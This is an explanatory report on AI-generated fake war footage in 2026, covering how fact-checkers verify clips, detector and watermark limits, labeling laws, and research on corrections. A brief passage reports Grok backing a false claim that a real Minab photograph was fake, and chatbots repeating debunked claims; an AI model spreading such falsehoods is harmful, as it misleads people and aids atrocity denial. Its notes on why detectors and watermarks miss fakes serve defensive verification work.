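An estimated quarter of the fact-checks that EDMO's members published about the Iran war in March 2026 involved AI content. This is a rough estimate, because EDMO did not publish an AI share for the war alone. Its members published 665 fact-checks about the war that month and 338 about AI content on any subject, so the share could be at most 51%. The estimate of a quarter assumes that AI content made up 17% of March's fact-checks on other subjects, the same as its share of all fact-checks in February. That would account for about 174 of the 338, leaving 164 about the war.

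Part of the increase also came before the war, as the AI share had already reached 20% in January 2026. Brookings found that the proportion of Community Notes on X mentioning AI had risen from 1.5% around the 2024 American election to 7% or 8%, and had stayed there for two months.

Each of these counts has biases. Fact-checkers choose what to check, and may prefer AI fakes because readers find them interesting. Brookings searched the notes for words such as "bot" and "Gemini", so it would count a note accusing someone of running a bot even if the post contained no AI picture. Some notes also wrongly call real footage AI-generated. But volunteers will miss the most convincing fakes, which lowers the count.

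Old footage with a new caption was therefore probably still the most common kind of fake in March 2026, and a ban on AI video would not have stopped most of the fakes. The Quint's fact-checkers noticed much less recaptioned footage than in earlier wars, though.

### What the fakes changed

A count of hundreds of millions of views can overstate how many people were fooled, because the same person may scroll past a video five times and fake accounts can inflate the total. Most fakes reach few people. Cyabra counted more than 37,000 AI-generated or manipulated items and 145 million views in the first week, an average of about 3,900 views each.

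Some of the most successful propaganda showed no attack. The two networks that ISD studied got more than a billion views in a month, but that total includes every kind of post. One network's most popular post listed the countries whose ships could pass through the Strait of Hormuz, and the other's repeated a rumor that the Israeli prime minister was dead. ISD concluded that the networks aimed to "amuse and entertain" their audiences rather than convince them. Someone who shares fake footage of a strike on Tel Aviv because they support Iran may not care much whether the strike happened.

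Alexios Mantzarlis, a veteran fact-checker, told the Reuters Institute that people scroll past war pictures without examining them, but that the impression can stay in the back of their minds. This is plausible, but researchers cannot test it with the view counts. They would have to ask people what they believed before and after seeing a fake, and compare their answers with those of people who had not seen it.

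There is better evidence that fakes misled journalists. According to the Institute for War & Peace Reporting, major Israeli broadcasters aired old videos and AI-generated content as real in both wars, and in one case presented flight simulator footage as actual bombing. Television brings a fake to a new audience and makes it more believable, so a few such mistakes may matter more than millions of views on X.

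At least one fake story reached President Trump. In the first days of the 2026 war, X users claimed that Iran had sunk the American aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln. One post had 8 million views by midday on March 2, according to PolitiFact, although the US military had said the day before that Iran had not hit the ship. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims Iran used AI to fake footage of US carrier* (2026), Trump later said he had called a general because the carrier seemed to be burning, and the general told him nobody had fired a bullet at it.

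Trump blamed AI, but Marchl and colleagues found that a video of the supposed attack dated from June 2025 and a photograph from June 2013. A phone call settled the matter regardless of which images Trump had seen. He may have seen a different clip, but if he didn't, the most prominent example of an AI fake reaching a wartime leader involved only old images.

The effects of the fake footage on markets and evacuations are harder to isolate than those of the fake Pentagon explosion, because real attacks were disrupting energy supplies and transport in March 2026. An investor who sold shares after seeing fake footage of the Burj Khalifa burning might well have sold them anyway, and a tourist who left Dubai could have been fleeing real missiles. The fakes could have added to the panic even if the data show no separate effect.

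Sam Dubberley of Human Rights Watch told the Reuters Institute that fakes had slowed his team's investigations of possible war crimes but had not fundamentally changed how it conducts them. Investigators now also have to show that genuine pictures are not synthetic, because people increasingly dismiss real footage as fake.

### Could a fake start a nuclear crisis?

The worst outcome would be a fake that helped push nuclear-armed states into war. Some fakes from the two Iran conflicts depicted things that could contribute to such a war. In June 2025, while people speculated about whether the United States would bomb Iran's nuclear sites, AI pictures showed American B-2 bombers over Tehran. In 2026, The Quint found a fabricated video of an Iranian attack on an Indian vessel. It also found deepfakes of Indian ministers and officers supporting Israel, some of them spread by accounts in Pakistan.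 India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons, and neither was a party to the war. The Indian government's fact-checkers publicly debunked the ship video.

A politician can react to a false story before checking it. In December 2016, Pakistan's defense minister, Khawaja Asif, read an invented report that Israel had threatened his country with a nuclear attack. He responded on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel pointed out that the report was false, and nothing further came of it.

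Skeptics can reasonably reply that no government would launch missiles because of a social media post. A nuclear-armed government has radar and its own satellites, and it can telephone its officers, as Trump did. If a video shows a burning air base and the base commander says nothing has happened, the government will dismiss the video. A faked satellite picture is particularly unlikely to fool a government that can photograph the same place itself.

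Stopping the trains at Lancaster because of a doubtful picture made sense, since doing so caused little harm. A missile launch can do serious harm and can't be reversed, so a government should demand far better evidence than a picture before ordering one.

Intermediate steps, such as putting forces on alert or moving aircraft out of reach, are more dangerous. They are easy enough that a cautious government might take them in response to a doubtful report. But an enemy can see these steps and may mistake them for preparations to attack, then put its own forces on alert. The first government would then have real evidence of danger, even after learning that the original picture was fake.

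Public anger could have a similar effect. Leaders who know that a video of a bombed city is fake may still face millions of citizens who believe it and want revenge. No one has shown that nearly that many people believed the Iran fakes, and a government could publish its own evidence to calm people down. That would be harder if the fake exaggerated a real attack, as the Bahrain picture did, because officials would have to admit that the enemy had hit the base before they could explain how little damage it did.

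## Checking the fake video of a missile strike at Riyadh airport

On October 8, 2026, Yemen's Houthi movement attacked King Khalid International Airport in Riyadh and destroyed a Saudia airliner. The attack killed three Saudis, including an airline pilot, according to AsiaOne's *Saudi authorities say 3 killed in Houthi-claimed attacks on Riyadh airport* (2026). The same day, an account on X posted a fake video of a missile hitting a parked airliner and blowing it apart, and called it new footage of the attack. As with the fake satellite picture of the Bahrain base, true reports of the attack made the fake harder to dismiss.

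The next day, the American fact-checking site Lead Stories called the footage fabricated in *FAKE Video Shows Missile Striking Saudia Airliner At Airport In Riyadh* (2026). On October 15, the British charity Full Fact published *AI video of plane at Riyadh airport exploding circulates online* (2026), apparently about the same clip, and concluded that it was made with AI.

A second attack on October 10 killed more than ten people and injured over 300, according to the Chinese newspaper Legal Daily (法治日报, 2026). The newspaper also reported that posts with fake or misattributed videos of the airport had drawn up to nearly a million views. Hutchinson (2026), in *Old and fake videos shared as Riyadh airport attacks*, found that one later clip was AI-generated and another showed old footage from Dubai, but a compilation included a genuine video from Riyadh. A checker therefore has to judge each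 clip separately, even when several are edited into one video.

### Finding the earliest copy

Fact-checkers usually start by looking for the earliest copy of a video, because one that was online before an attack can't show it. They take still frames from the video and run a reverse image search, which looks for similar pictures on the web. This catches a lot of recycled footage. In March 2026, people shared a video of a fire as the aftermath of a drone attack on the US embassy in Riyadh, but Full Fact's *Video of blaze doesn’t show aftermath of drone attack on US embassy* traced it to a YouTube upload of February 6, weeks before the attack.

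It can also catch old AI fakes. *Dated AI video used to falsely claim Iran struck Israeli airport* (2026), by Annie Lab, a fact-checking project at the University of Hong Kong, examined a video that an X account posted on August 9. A missile-related incident happened at the airport later, when the video was already online.

An early copy is often sharper too, because platforms compress a video again each time somebody reposts it. Full Fact checked a grainy compilation of supposed Israeli strikes on Iran and found a much clearer version on Instagram. The mistakes in three of the four clips were easier to see in that version, and the fourth clip was probably real.

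Lead Stories searched for the Riyadh clip with Google Lens, a reverse image search tool. It also searched Google News and Yahoo News for the airport's name, and found several photos and videos of smoke or wreckage but none of the missile hitting the plane. The lack of other footage of the strike is a reason for suspicion, though not a strong one on the first day, because genuine witness footage also starts out on one person's phone. It becomes a stronger reason as time passes and no news organization confirms the clip.

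### Comparing the clip with the real wreckage

The strongest evidence came from Lead Stories' comparison of the video with a photograph of the wreckage that The Telegraph had published. The terminal's roofline and the distance between the plane and the building were different in the two.

The roofline is the better clue of the two because an explosion or a tow crew could move the airliner, but neither would give the terminal a different roof. The clip doesn't show what happened to that plane, whichever software produced it.

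A checker needs reliable pictures of the aftermath before making this comparison, because early reports are often incomplete. One of the first accounts of the attack, AsiaOne's *Plane damaged at Riyadh airport as Houthis escalate attacks, sources say* (2026), described the plane as "badly damaged". A checker who relied on this could have dismissed a genuine photograph of a burnt-out wreck.

If nobody has published a picture of the aftermath, maps and satellite images can help. Lead Stories' *FAKE Image Shows U.S. Embassy In Saudi Arabia On Fire* (2026) compared another fake from Riyadh with both real footage and a satellite view. AFP's video showed little damage, whereas the fake had nearly the whole complex in flames. The embassy in the fake was also roughly rectangular, but the satellite view showed a much larger, sprawling one. Thai PBS's *Viral video claiming Iranian attack on Dubai Airport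 confirmed as AI-generated* found that the word "DUBAI", which appears on the ground in the fake, isn't there on Google Maps.

The same method, called geolocation, can confirm that pictures are real. After the deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, journalists from several European broadcasters located the school. According to the EBU, they used satellite images and the Farsi signs on two nearby Revolutionary Guard buildings, then confirmed the area with witnesses' videos.

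However, a mismatch with real photographs is much stronger evidence that a video is fake than a match is that it is real. EBU Spotlight's *AI-generated video of attack on Sanaa airport based on genuine photo* describes a fake made from a real picture of an Israeli strike in Yemen. Social media users often posted the two side by side, with a credit to Reuters, which made the video look authentic. The maker of the Riyadh fake could presumably have generated it from The Telegraph's photograph, and the roofline would then have been right.

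### What munitions specialists can add

Verifying footage of a strike generally includes checking the weapon and the blast. A munitions specialist can often identify a weapon from its shape, its flight or the fragments it leaves, and can judge whether the damage is consistent with that weapon. The Houthis said they had fired two cruise missiles at the airport, so a specialist could check whether the object in the clip looked and moved like a cruise missile, and whether the explosion it showed would have left the wreckage in the photographs.

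Specialists can work out whose missile appears in a video, as they did after the attack on Kyiv's Okhmatdyt children's hospital in July 2024. Russia blamed a Ukrainian air-defense missile. The investigative group Bellingcat compared a witness's video of the falling missile with a three-dimensional model of a Russian Kh-101 cruise missile and found that they matched. United Nations monitors who visited the site also thought a direct hit much more likely than damage from an intercepted weapon. The video was genuine and the hospital had clearly been hit, but a search for the earliest copy of the video could not have shown whose missile it was.

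One way to check a video of an explosion is to time the delay between the flash and the sound. Sound travels at about 340 meters per second, so a camera one kilometer away should record the bang roughly three seconds after the flash. If the two arrive together, the camera was much closer than it seems or somebody added the sound. A missing delay is only a reason to look further, because people also put new soundtracks on real footage.

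A specialist can learn little from a missile that appears for three blurry frames. An unexpected weapon is also weak evidence of a fake, since armed groups sometimes use weapons they weren't known to have.

### Looking for generation errors

Lead Stories next slowed the video to half speed. A service vehicle about the size of a golf cart turned as flat as a cardboard cutout when the blast threw it. The debris shrank as it tumbled across the tarmac, until it was no bigger than a car panel.

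A second mistake hints at how someone made the video. The white vehicle had a yellow front, but the yellow belonged to a lift behind it. Lead Stories thought the tool that added the explosion had merged the two objects. If so, the maker probably started with a picture of a parked airliner and used a generator to show it exploding.

Errors like these are good evidence because poor video quality doesn't easily explain them. Compression can blur a vehicle or make its edges blocky, but it doesn't give the vehicle the paint of the machine behind it. Full Fact's *Likely AI image of destroyed planes* describes an equally clear case, in which a plane's windows continued across a gap where part of the cabin was missing.

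The absence of such errors is much weaker evidence. Generators make fewer of them every year, and few are likely to appear in a five-second clip that shows mostly smoke.

### Five tools that found nothing

Finally, Lead Stories ran the video and screenshots from it through five detection tools: Hive Moderation, SynthID Detector, Sightengine, OpenAI's Verify and TruthScan. None found a strong sign of AI. Lead Stories pointed out that this didn't rule AI out, and rightly kept its verdict.

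The five tools don't all work the same way. Hive, for example, is a classifier trained to recognize statistical differences between real and generated media. SynthID Detector looks only for a watermark that Google's generators add, and Verify presumably does the same for OpenAI's. Neither would detect a video made with another company's generator, even if it were obviously fake.

It is less clear why the classifiers missed it. If most of the picture was a real photograph, only part of it would contain traces of a generator, and X's compression may have removed some of those. The generator may also have been too new for the classifiers to recognize.

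The same kinds of tool did far better a month later, when all five that Lead Stories used on a picture of a damaged skyscraper identified it as AI-generated (*FAKE Image Of Aramco Tower In Riyadh After Houthi Attack Is AI-Generated*, 2026). But when Thai PBS checked the fake Dubai airport video, a tool gave the video a score of only 58%, and the map was much more useful.

### Why most alarms can be false

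The chance that a video is fake depends on both its score and the base rate, which is how common fakes are among the videos being checked. A score of 58%, or even 99%, is therefore not the chance that the video is fake.

Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real clips. The table shows what happens when it checks 1,000 clips.

| | A fifth of clips are fake | 2% of clips are fake |
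|---|---|---|
| Fake clips | 200 | 20 |
| Fakes it flags | 180 | 18 |
| Real clips it wrongly flags | 40 | 49 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 82% | 27% |
| Fakes it misses | 20 | 2 |
| Share of unflagged clips that are fake | 2.6% | 0.2% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. In the second, there are so many real clips that 5% of them outnumber all the fakes. The calculation is simpler with odds. This detector is 18 times as likely to flag a fake as a real clip (90% divided by 5%), so an alarm multiplies the odds that a clip is fake by 18:

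- If a fifth are fake, the odds go from 1:4 to 18:4, which is 82%.
- If 2% are fake, they go from 1:49 to 18:49, which is 27%.

A fact-checker's position is closer to the first column, because people mostly send in videos that already look suspicious. A platform that scans every upload is probably closer to the second. If 2% of clips are fake, the platform's detector could wrongly flag only about one real clip in 1,000 for 95% of its alarms to be right.

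Mistaking real images for fakes also does harm. After the strike on the school in Minab, people accused the Spanish broadcaster RTVE of publishing a fake picture of the destruction. The picture was real, but Grok's answers supported the accusation for hours. In a trial of chatbots, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. A detector that wrongly flagged one picture in 20 would give people many more chances to deny real deaths.

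The same arithmetic applies to the five tools that found nothing in the Riyadh clip. Suppose a checker who has seen the wrong roofline thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that the clip is real. A real clip is 9.5 times as likely as a fake to pass the detector (95% divided by 10%), so one clean result raises that chance to just under 1%. But if all five tools were this good and their mistakes were independent, five clean results would raise it to almost 99%, and the checker would have to conclude that the clip was real despite the wrong roofline.

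Five clean results may be only slightly better evidence that a video is real than one, because the tools' errors aren't independent. All the classifiers are likely to miss a fake that is heavily compressed or comes from an unfamiliar generator, and the two watermark readers aren't designed to detect most fakes.

### How accurate people and tools are

Published accuracy figures lag behind the generators. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (2025), Roca and colleagues at Microsoft analyzed about 287,000 judgments by more than 12,500 people, who were right 62% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. People did best with portraits and had particular trouble with landscapes, including city scenes, which suggests they would also struggle with a picture of a burning skyline. Microsoft's own detector scored above 95% on the same pictures, most of which came from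 generators older than 2025.

Detectors tend to do worse outside the laboratory. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra and colleagues, 2025) tested them on fakes that had circulated on social media. Open-source video detectors scored about half as high on a standard measure as they had on earlier academic tests. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts.

*Video Reality Test* (2025) used newer fakes, including some from Google's Veo 3.1. Human experts told real videos from generated ones about 81% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the general-purpose AI models tested as judges, was right 56% of the time against Veo's videos, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. The clips were quiet close-ups of people handling objects, so experts might do better or worse with shaky footage of a fire.

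Fact-checks cover only a handful of examples from the generators of late 2026, too few to give a reliable accuracy rate for detection tools. Several of the verdicts also rest mainly on the tools' own results, so counting them as successes for the tools would be circular. The Riyadh airliner clip is more informative because the tools failed on it and other evidence showed it was fake.

### The Kerch bridge video and what a watermark proves

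On the nights before November 16 and 17, 2026, Ukraine attacked the Kerch Strait bridge, which connects Russia with occupied Crimea. An X account called Sueta then posted a video of huge sections of the bridge lying in the water. Lead Stories' *FAKE AI-Generated 'Sueta' Video Shows Damage To Kerch Strait Bridge* (2026) found that this video and another with the same logo from the day before were both AI-generated.

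The caption was partly true. It claimed that an arch and the road beneath it had collapsed, and Ukraine's security service also said the attack had destroyed an arch and a span of road.

Hive rated the video 98.6% likely to contain AI-generated content. SynthID found a hidden watermark showing that someone had "made or edited" the video with Google AI.

Google's software embeds this kind of watermark in the picture itself, making tiny changes across the pixels that people can't see but a matching detector can recognize. Google designed it to survive cropping, filters and compression, and in these cases it evidently survived being posted on X. It also turned up in a fake video of damage to another Riyadh skyscraper, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE PIF Tower Video Does NOT Show Real Damage From Houthi Attack* (2026). The site's archived copy of that video was only 320 pixels wide.

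Technology companies and news organizations developed the C2PA standard for provenance data. Under this standard, the software that makes a picture attaches a record of how it made the picture. It also calculates a short code from the picture's contents and signs the whole record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature, and if somebody has changed the picture, the code no longer matches. A camera can sign its photographs in the same way, so provenance data can also support a claim that a picture is real.

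The record can be lost because it is stored alongside the picture. A screenshot doesn't copy it, and many platforms remove it when they process an upload. The Washington Post tested this in October 2025 by posting a Sora video to eight platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any indication that it wasn't real.

| Type of mark | Does it survive reposting? | What finding it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Visible logo, such as Sora's | Yes, unless someone crops or covers it | Probably a particular generator, though anyone can copy a logo |
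| Provenance data (C2PA) | Often not | Who signed the record, and that nobody has changed the file since |
| Hidden watermark (SynthID) | Usually, but not always | That a particular company's AI made or edited the picture |

Something as simple as a logo can be enough to show that a video is AI-generated. Full Fact's *AI-generated video shared with claims it shows Iran attack on US airbase* identified a video of a supposed attack in Qatar as fake from the Sora logo still on it.

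A SynthID watermark shows that a Google tool made or edited an image. If a witness used a Google tool to sharpen a genuine photograph of the bridge, the result could carry the same watermark as a complete invention. In the Kerch case, Hive's result and the account's earlier fake make invention much more likely. Evidence from the scene is better still. For example, Full Fact's *Fake image of Ryanair plane after passenger was nearly sucked out* reports both an OpenAI watermark and damage that didn't match real photographs of the cabin.

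The absence of an AI watermark is almost no evidence that a video is real. Lead Stories checked a video of Dubai's Burj Al Arab hotel on fire that its uploader had labeled as altered or synthetic. *Video Does NOT Show Burj Al Arab In Jumeirah Burning* (2026) reports that Google's detector found no sign of Google's AI, presumably because the maker had used a different tool.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of fakes come from Google's tools and that 90% of those keep their watermark. Only 27% of all fakes would have one. If a checker thought a clip was equally likely to be real or fake and then found no watermark, the chance that it was fake would fall only from 50% to 42%. Users of open-weight generators can also leave the watermark out, so videos made to deceive may be the least likely to have one.

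### The labeling laws in force in December 2026

Three large jurisdictions now require AI companies to mark what their generators make.

China's rules took effect first, on September 1, 2025. Companies must embed hidden data in AI-generated files and add a visible label where the content could mislead the public. Platforms must check for that data and tell users when a post is, or may be, AI-generated. The rules also forbid maliciously removing the labels.

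Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which began to apply on August 2, 2026, requires companies to mark generated pictures, video and sound in a way that software can detect. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must also disclose it, with looser rules for art and satire. Under a deal that the European Parliament and national governments reached in May 2026, companies with generators on the market before August had until December 2 to comply with the marking rule. The fakes of the Riyadh airliner and the Kerch bridge both appeared before that deadline.

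California's AI Transparency Act was due to take effect on January 1, 2026, but the state postponed it to August 2. It applies to generators with more than a million monthly users. Their makers must put a hidden disclosure in each picture, video or sound recording, offer users a visible one, and provide a free tool that lets the public check whether a file came from their system.

These laws should make checks like the one on the Kerch video more common, since more generators will put a checkable mark on their output. They would do less to stop a determined hoaxer. The EU's disclosure duty doesn't cover purely personal use, although an account that earns money from video views might well count as professional. A company's mark only helps viewers if the platform keeps it and shows it to them. California will require large platforms to display provenance data from January 1, 2027.

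## Whether corrections work, and when experts should not publish the error

Identifying a fake does little good unless the people who saw it learn of the correction and believe it. Experiments suggest that corrections slow the spread of false posts and weaken belief in them, but most come late and few remove a fake's influence completely.

### How much a note on X slows a false post

*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) studied 40,078 posts on X from March to June 2023. Volunteers had proposed a Community Note for each post, but X attached notes to only 6,757. The study compared each of those with posts that never got a note but had spread in much the same way up to the time the note was attached.

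In the 48 hours after a note appeared, a post gained 46.1% fewer reposts and 13.5% fewer views than the comparison predicted. Over a post's whole life, the reductions were only 11.6% and 5.5%. The two repost figures imply that about three-quarters of the reposts happened before the note appeared.

| Time from post to note | Fall in reposts after the note | Fall in all reposts |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
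| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

The slowest notes may even have drawn attention to old posts, which gained 13.6% more views than expected after the note.

Much of the research on corrections uses written claims, but volunteers' notes seem to work at least as well on images and video. Notes cut later reposts by 50.7% for posts with one image and 45.6% for posts with one video, compared with 37.9% for text alone. Notes about altered media had some of the largest effects. However, these posts date from 2023, before generators could make a convincing video of a missile strike. The effect may also be larger for pictures because volunteers find it easier to write a decisive note about them.

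Other estimates conflict. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites one research team that first found a 61% reduction in the spread of misleading posts and later found no effect on engagement. Delay could explain part of the conflict, because a note that works well once it appears can still make little difference to a post's total reach if it appears late.

How well a correction works may also depend on the audience. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of research on the program, notes work particularly well against rumors that people want to be true, while links to related news articles work better against rumors that people fear. A fake video of Tel Aviv in flames is a rumor that supporters of Iran want to be true and that people with family in Israel fear.

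### Most notes come too late to stop a panic

*Beyond the Crowd* (2025) examined about 30,000 notes on health posts. The median wait for a first note was 10.4 hours, and volunteers took another 7.2 hours to reach a verdict on whether it was helpful. Almost 88% of the notes never got enough votes for a verdict. The study did not look at posts about war, but *Better with Experience* (2026) found delays of several hours for text, images and video alike.

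A typical note would therefore appear roughly 18 hours after the post. For the fake Pentagon explosion, that would have been almost 4 a.m. the next day, but share prices recovered within ten minutes. At Lancaster, Network Rail reopened the line after an hour and a half. Notes are more useful against war fakes, which can circulate for weeks.

Notes also have a limited effect because few posts get them. In Slaughter's study, 17% of posts got a note. If those posts were as popular as the rest, notes prevented only about 2% of all reposts (17% of 11.6%). Some of the posts without notes may not have deserved one, though.

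Ordinary users fact-check misleading posts on X much faster than Community Notes contributors do. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) found that more than 99% of the misleading posts it studied had a fact-checking reply before anyone wrote a note. But a popular post can have hundreds of replies, and few people read them all.

Corrections should at least be quick when an old fake returns. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows American Carrier On Fire After Iranian Missile Attack* (2026) debunked a video that people were sharing as new in September, although it had been online since at least March. X now automatically adds an existing note to other posts that contain the same image, which should help. Chatbots are less dependable. When Full Fact (2026) asked several about fakes and false claims, they gave false answers even after Full Fact had published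 its fact-checks.

### Labels help with AI pictures but can make other fakes more believable

In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union to judge 24 social media posts. Each post had an AI-generated or human-made picture and a true or false caption. A control group saw no labels. The others saw "AI-Generated" labels on AI pictures, though for some participants a third of the posts were mislabeled.

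People correctly rejected false claims that came with AI pictures 84.9% of the time when the picture had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. But people who saw labels were more likely to believe false claims that came with ordinary photographs, and less likely to believe true claims that came with AI pictures. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, although the difference was only just statistically significant.

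Relying on AI labels is a serious problem in wartime, when much of the false material is real footage with a misleading caption. A viewer who has learned to look for the labels may take the lack of one on a video from 2015 as a sign that it shows yesterday's attack.

Participants were also skeptical to begin with. The published averages imply that they believed only about 40% of the true claims. The researchers avoided clearly partisan posts, so labels might have less effect in a war, where many viewers have already chosen a side. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) analyzed comments on an AI-generated recording from the war in Sudan, and only 10.3% of them mentioned AI. Another 16.4% accepted the footage but disputed the story that came with it. Commenters mostly seem to have judged the post by whether it suited their politics, although people who comment may be more partisan than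 those who only watch.

The wording of a label can affect whether people share a post. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues in which labels that only identified a post as AI-made reduced belief in it but hardly changed people's intention to engage with it. Labels that warned of harm did more to discourage people from sharing misinformation. The new laws in China, Europe and California mainly require companies to disclose that AI made a picture, and that kind of label does less to discourage sharing.

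Results from text may not carry over to pictures. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested an AI label on a written article with a representative sample of British adults. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy but had limited wider effects. A label ought to damage the credibility of a picture of an explosion much more, because an article can be accurate even if AI wrote it, while the picture is evidence only if somebody photographed the explosion.

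### People still rely on a video after a warning

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments that tested whether people could disregard a video they knew was fake. In the second, 275 Americans watched what looked like secret footage of a local official admitting to a bribe, then rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty).

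| What people saw | Average guilt rating |
|---|---|
| Video with noise over the confession | −0.29 |
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 |
| Deepfake, with a general warning that deepfakes exist | 0.73 |
| Deepfake, with a warning that this video was a deepfake | 0.62 |
| Real video, no warning | 2.18 |
| Real video, with the general warning | 1.49 |

The specific warning removed a little over 60% of the deepfake's effect. Many people who believed the warning still relied on the video. Some of them may have treated the confession as part of the story, because the official was fictional and they had no other evidence. But *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar result with 1,250 people in Britain and a deepfake witness to a hit-and-run.

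Both teams asked their questions within minutes of the video, so their results don't show whether a warning still works a week later. They also used videos of people talking, not of explosions. A fake video of an attack may be easier to correct, because a fact-checker can often establish what really happened. For example, viewers told only that a video of a bridge collapsing is fake are left wondering whether the bridge collapsed anyway, and a fact-checker can settle that with a live picture of the bridge.

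The general warning had the drawback of lowering the guilt rating for the real video by about 0.7 points, though it lowered the rating for the deepfake by twice as much. Each group had only about 40 people, so these figures are rough.

The 2023 experiment *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* also suggests that warnings make people doubt real videos. Participants watched four real videos and one deepfake after a warning that at least one was fake. Only 21.6% flagged the deepfake and no other video, barely more than the 20% expected from picking one video at random. Nearly half flagged more than one video. However, the words "at least one" may have encouraged this, and a warning on social media would rarely be so definite.

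When most pictures are real, a general warning about fakes can do more harm than good, even if it reduces trust only slightly. Suppose people see 1,000 real news pictures and 50 fakes, and believe 80% of each. If the warning lowers both figures to 70%, people believe five fewer fakes and 100 fewer real pictures. A warning about one particular fake avoids most of this lost trust in real pictures, if it is correct.

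### The graves at Minab

On February 28, 2026, American strikes hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths, most of them children. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) reports that when Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves, some opposition accounts run by Iranians abroad immediately called it AI-generated. Later checks confirmed that the photograph was authentic.

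Chesney and Citron predicted in 2019 that once people knew convincing fakes existed, someone incriminated by a genuine video could call it a fake. They named this the "liar's dividend". *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), on evidence at the International Criminal Court, argues that a commander who claims his voice was cloned can benefit even if the judges are not persuaded. The prosecution may still have to spend time proving that the recording is real.

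President Trump used a similar argument about Minab. *Trump Shrugs Off Minab Strike That Killed Over 100 Children* (Zhang, 2026) reports that in July he suggested photographs of American munitions at the school were AI and said that nobody would ever be able to say what had happened. Internal American investigations had already pointed to US responsibility. A week later, Democracy Now!'s *Trump Says Images of Bombed Iran School Could Be “AI”* (2026) reported that Sky News and the research group Forensic Architecture had identified the profile of a Tomahawk cruise missile in footage of a second wave of strikes. Only the United States had Tomahawks in this war.

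These cases show that people call real pictures fake, but not how many others believe the accusation or how much AI contributes to it. Governments denied atrocities long before image generators existed. Alimardani and Rigot report that many Iranians doubted the official death toll in the June 2025 war because their government had lied to them for decades. Without AI, the accounts that dismissed the Minab photograph might have said it was staged or came from another country.

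AI does make such accusations easier to support, since fakes of the same tragedy existed. The EBU reported that Iran's embassy in Austria published an AI-generated picture of a blood-spattered schoolbag. Anyone who wanted to dismiss the photograph of the graves could point to the schoolbag. People who use AI pictures to draw attention to a real atrocity can therefore make the real evidence less believable.

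Honest people also make false accusations. In 2025, users of the social network Bluesky decided that Saeed Ismail, a 22-year-old in Gaza who was raising money for food, was an AI creation. *The Rise of AI Is Making Life Even Harder for Real People* (Novak, 2025) reports that their evidence included the misspelled words "pealistic" and "spfcation" on his blanket. Ismail and the blanket were real. Cheap textiles often have decorative English that nobody has proofread, so garbled lettering is weaker evidence of AI than many people think.

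### Why experts can publish the mistakes in a fake photograph

Despite the risk of misunderstandings like this, fact-checkers should usually publish the errors they find. After the Minab strike, a British MP was among those who shared a picture of people leaning over children's body bags. Full Fact consulted Siwei Lyu, a digital forensics expert at the University at Buffalo, who found identical portraits on several shrouds and smears where other portraits should have had faces. Readers could see these errors in the picture for themselves.

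Openness also helps people defend genuine pictures. In March 2026, an organization on X accused The New York Times of publishing a manipulated photograph of a crowd in Tehran, citing, among other reasons, a uniform texture across the crowd and suspiciously even spacing of the flags. According to TheWrap's *New York Times Defends Tehran Square Image After Allegations of AI Manipulation*, the newspaper replied that the picture was genuine and that its photographer had taken it on March 9. Because the critics had given their reasons, other people could check those reasons against the photograph.

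Hoaxers can also learn from a published list of errors, but it comes too late to fix the fake that fact-checkers have just exposed, and most of the list won't apply to the next one. Developers have reason to fix distorted faces and limbs anyway, because ordinary customers complain about them.

### Why a weapons diagram is different

When a generated weapons diagram is nearly correct, an expert who explains its error may supply the knowledge that a novice lacked. That correction stays useful for as long as the weapon works, whereas a fake photograph of an attack usually matters for days or weeks.

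If an expert published five polished diagrams and marked the accurate one, a novice would know which to follow, even without an explanation. It is much safer to report only a total, such as three accurate pictures out of 30, because readers learn something about the generator but cannot tell which pictures to trust.

Evaluators therefore publish much less about weapons diagrams than fact-checkers do about fakes. OpenAI called DALL·E 3's diagrams inaccurate without listing the mistakes. It also reported that some pictures from Images 2.0 might help a novice, but it didn't publish those pictures. McCaslin and colleagues warn of "attention hazards", where a report encourages misuse simply by pointing people to a dangerous ability. They also recommend that an independent body, such as a government institute, see what developers withhold.

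A sensible division might look like this:

| Information | Fake attack picture | Generated weapons diagram |
|---|---|---|
| The picture | Publish, clearly marked as fake | Give to a vetted outside body |
| The list of errors | Publish | Give to a vetted outside body |
| Which pictures are accurate | Publish | Give to a vetted outside body |
| How many pictures experts examined and how many they judged useful | Publish | Publish |
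| How often the experts agreed | Publish | Publish |
| Whether safeguards were on during the test | Not relevant | Publish |

### Whether outsiders can check a secret finding

An obvious objection to secrecy is that it forces the public to take the developer's word. A company that wants to release a product has a reason to understate the danger, and companies in other industries have abused this kind of trust. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests on its diesel cars, and Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years.

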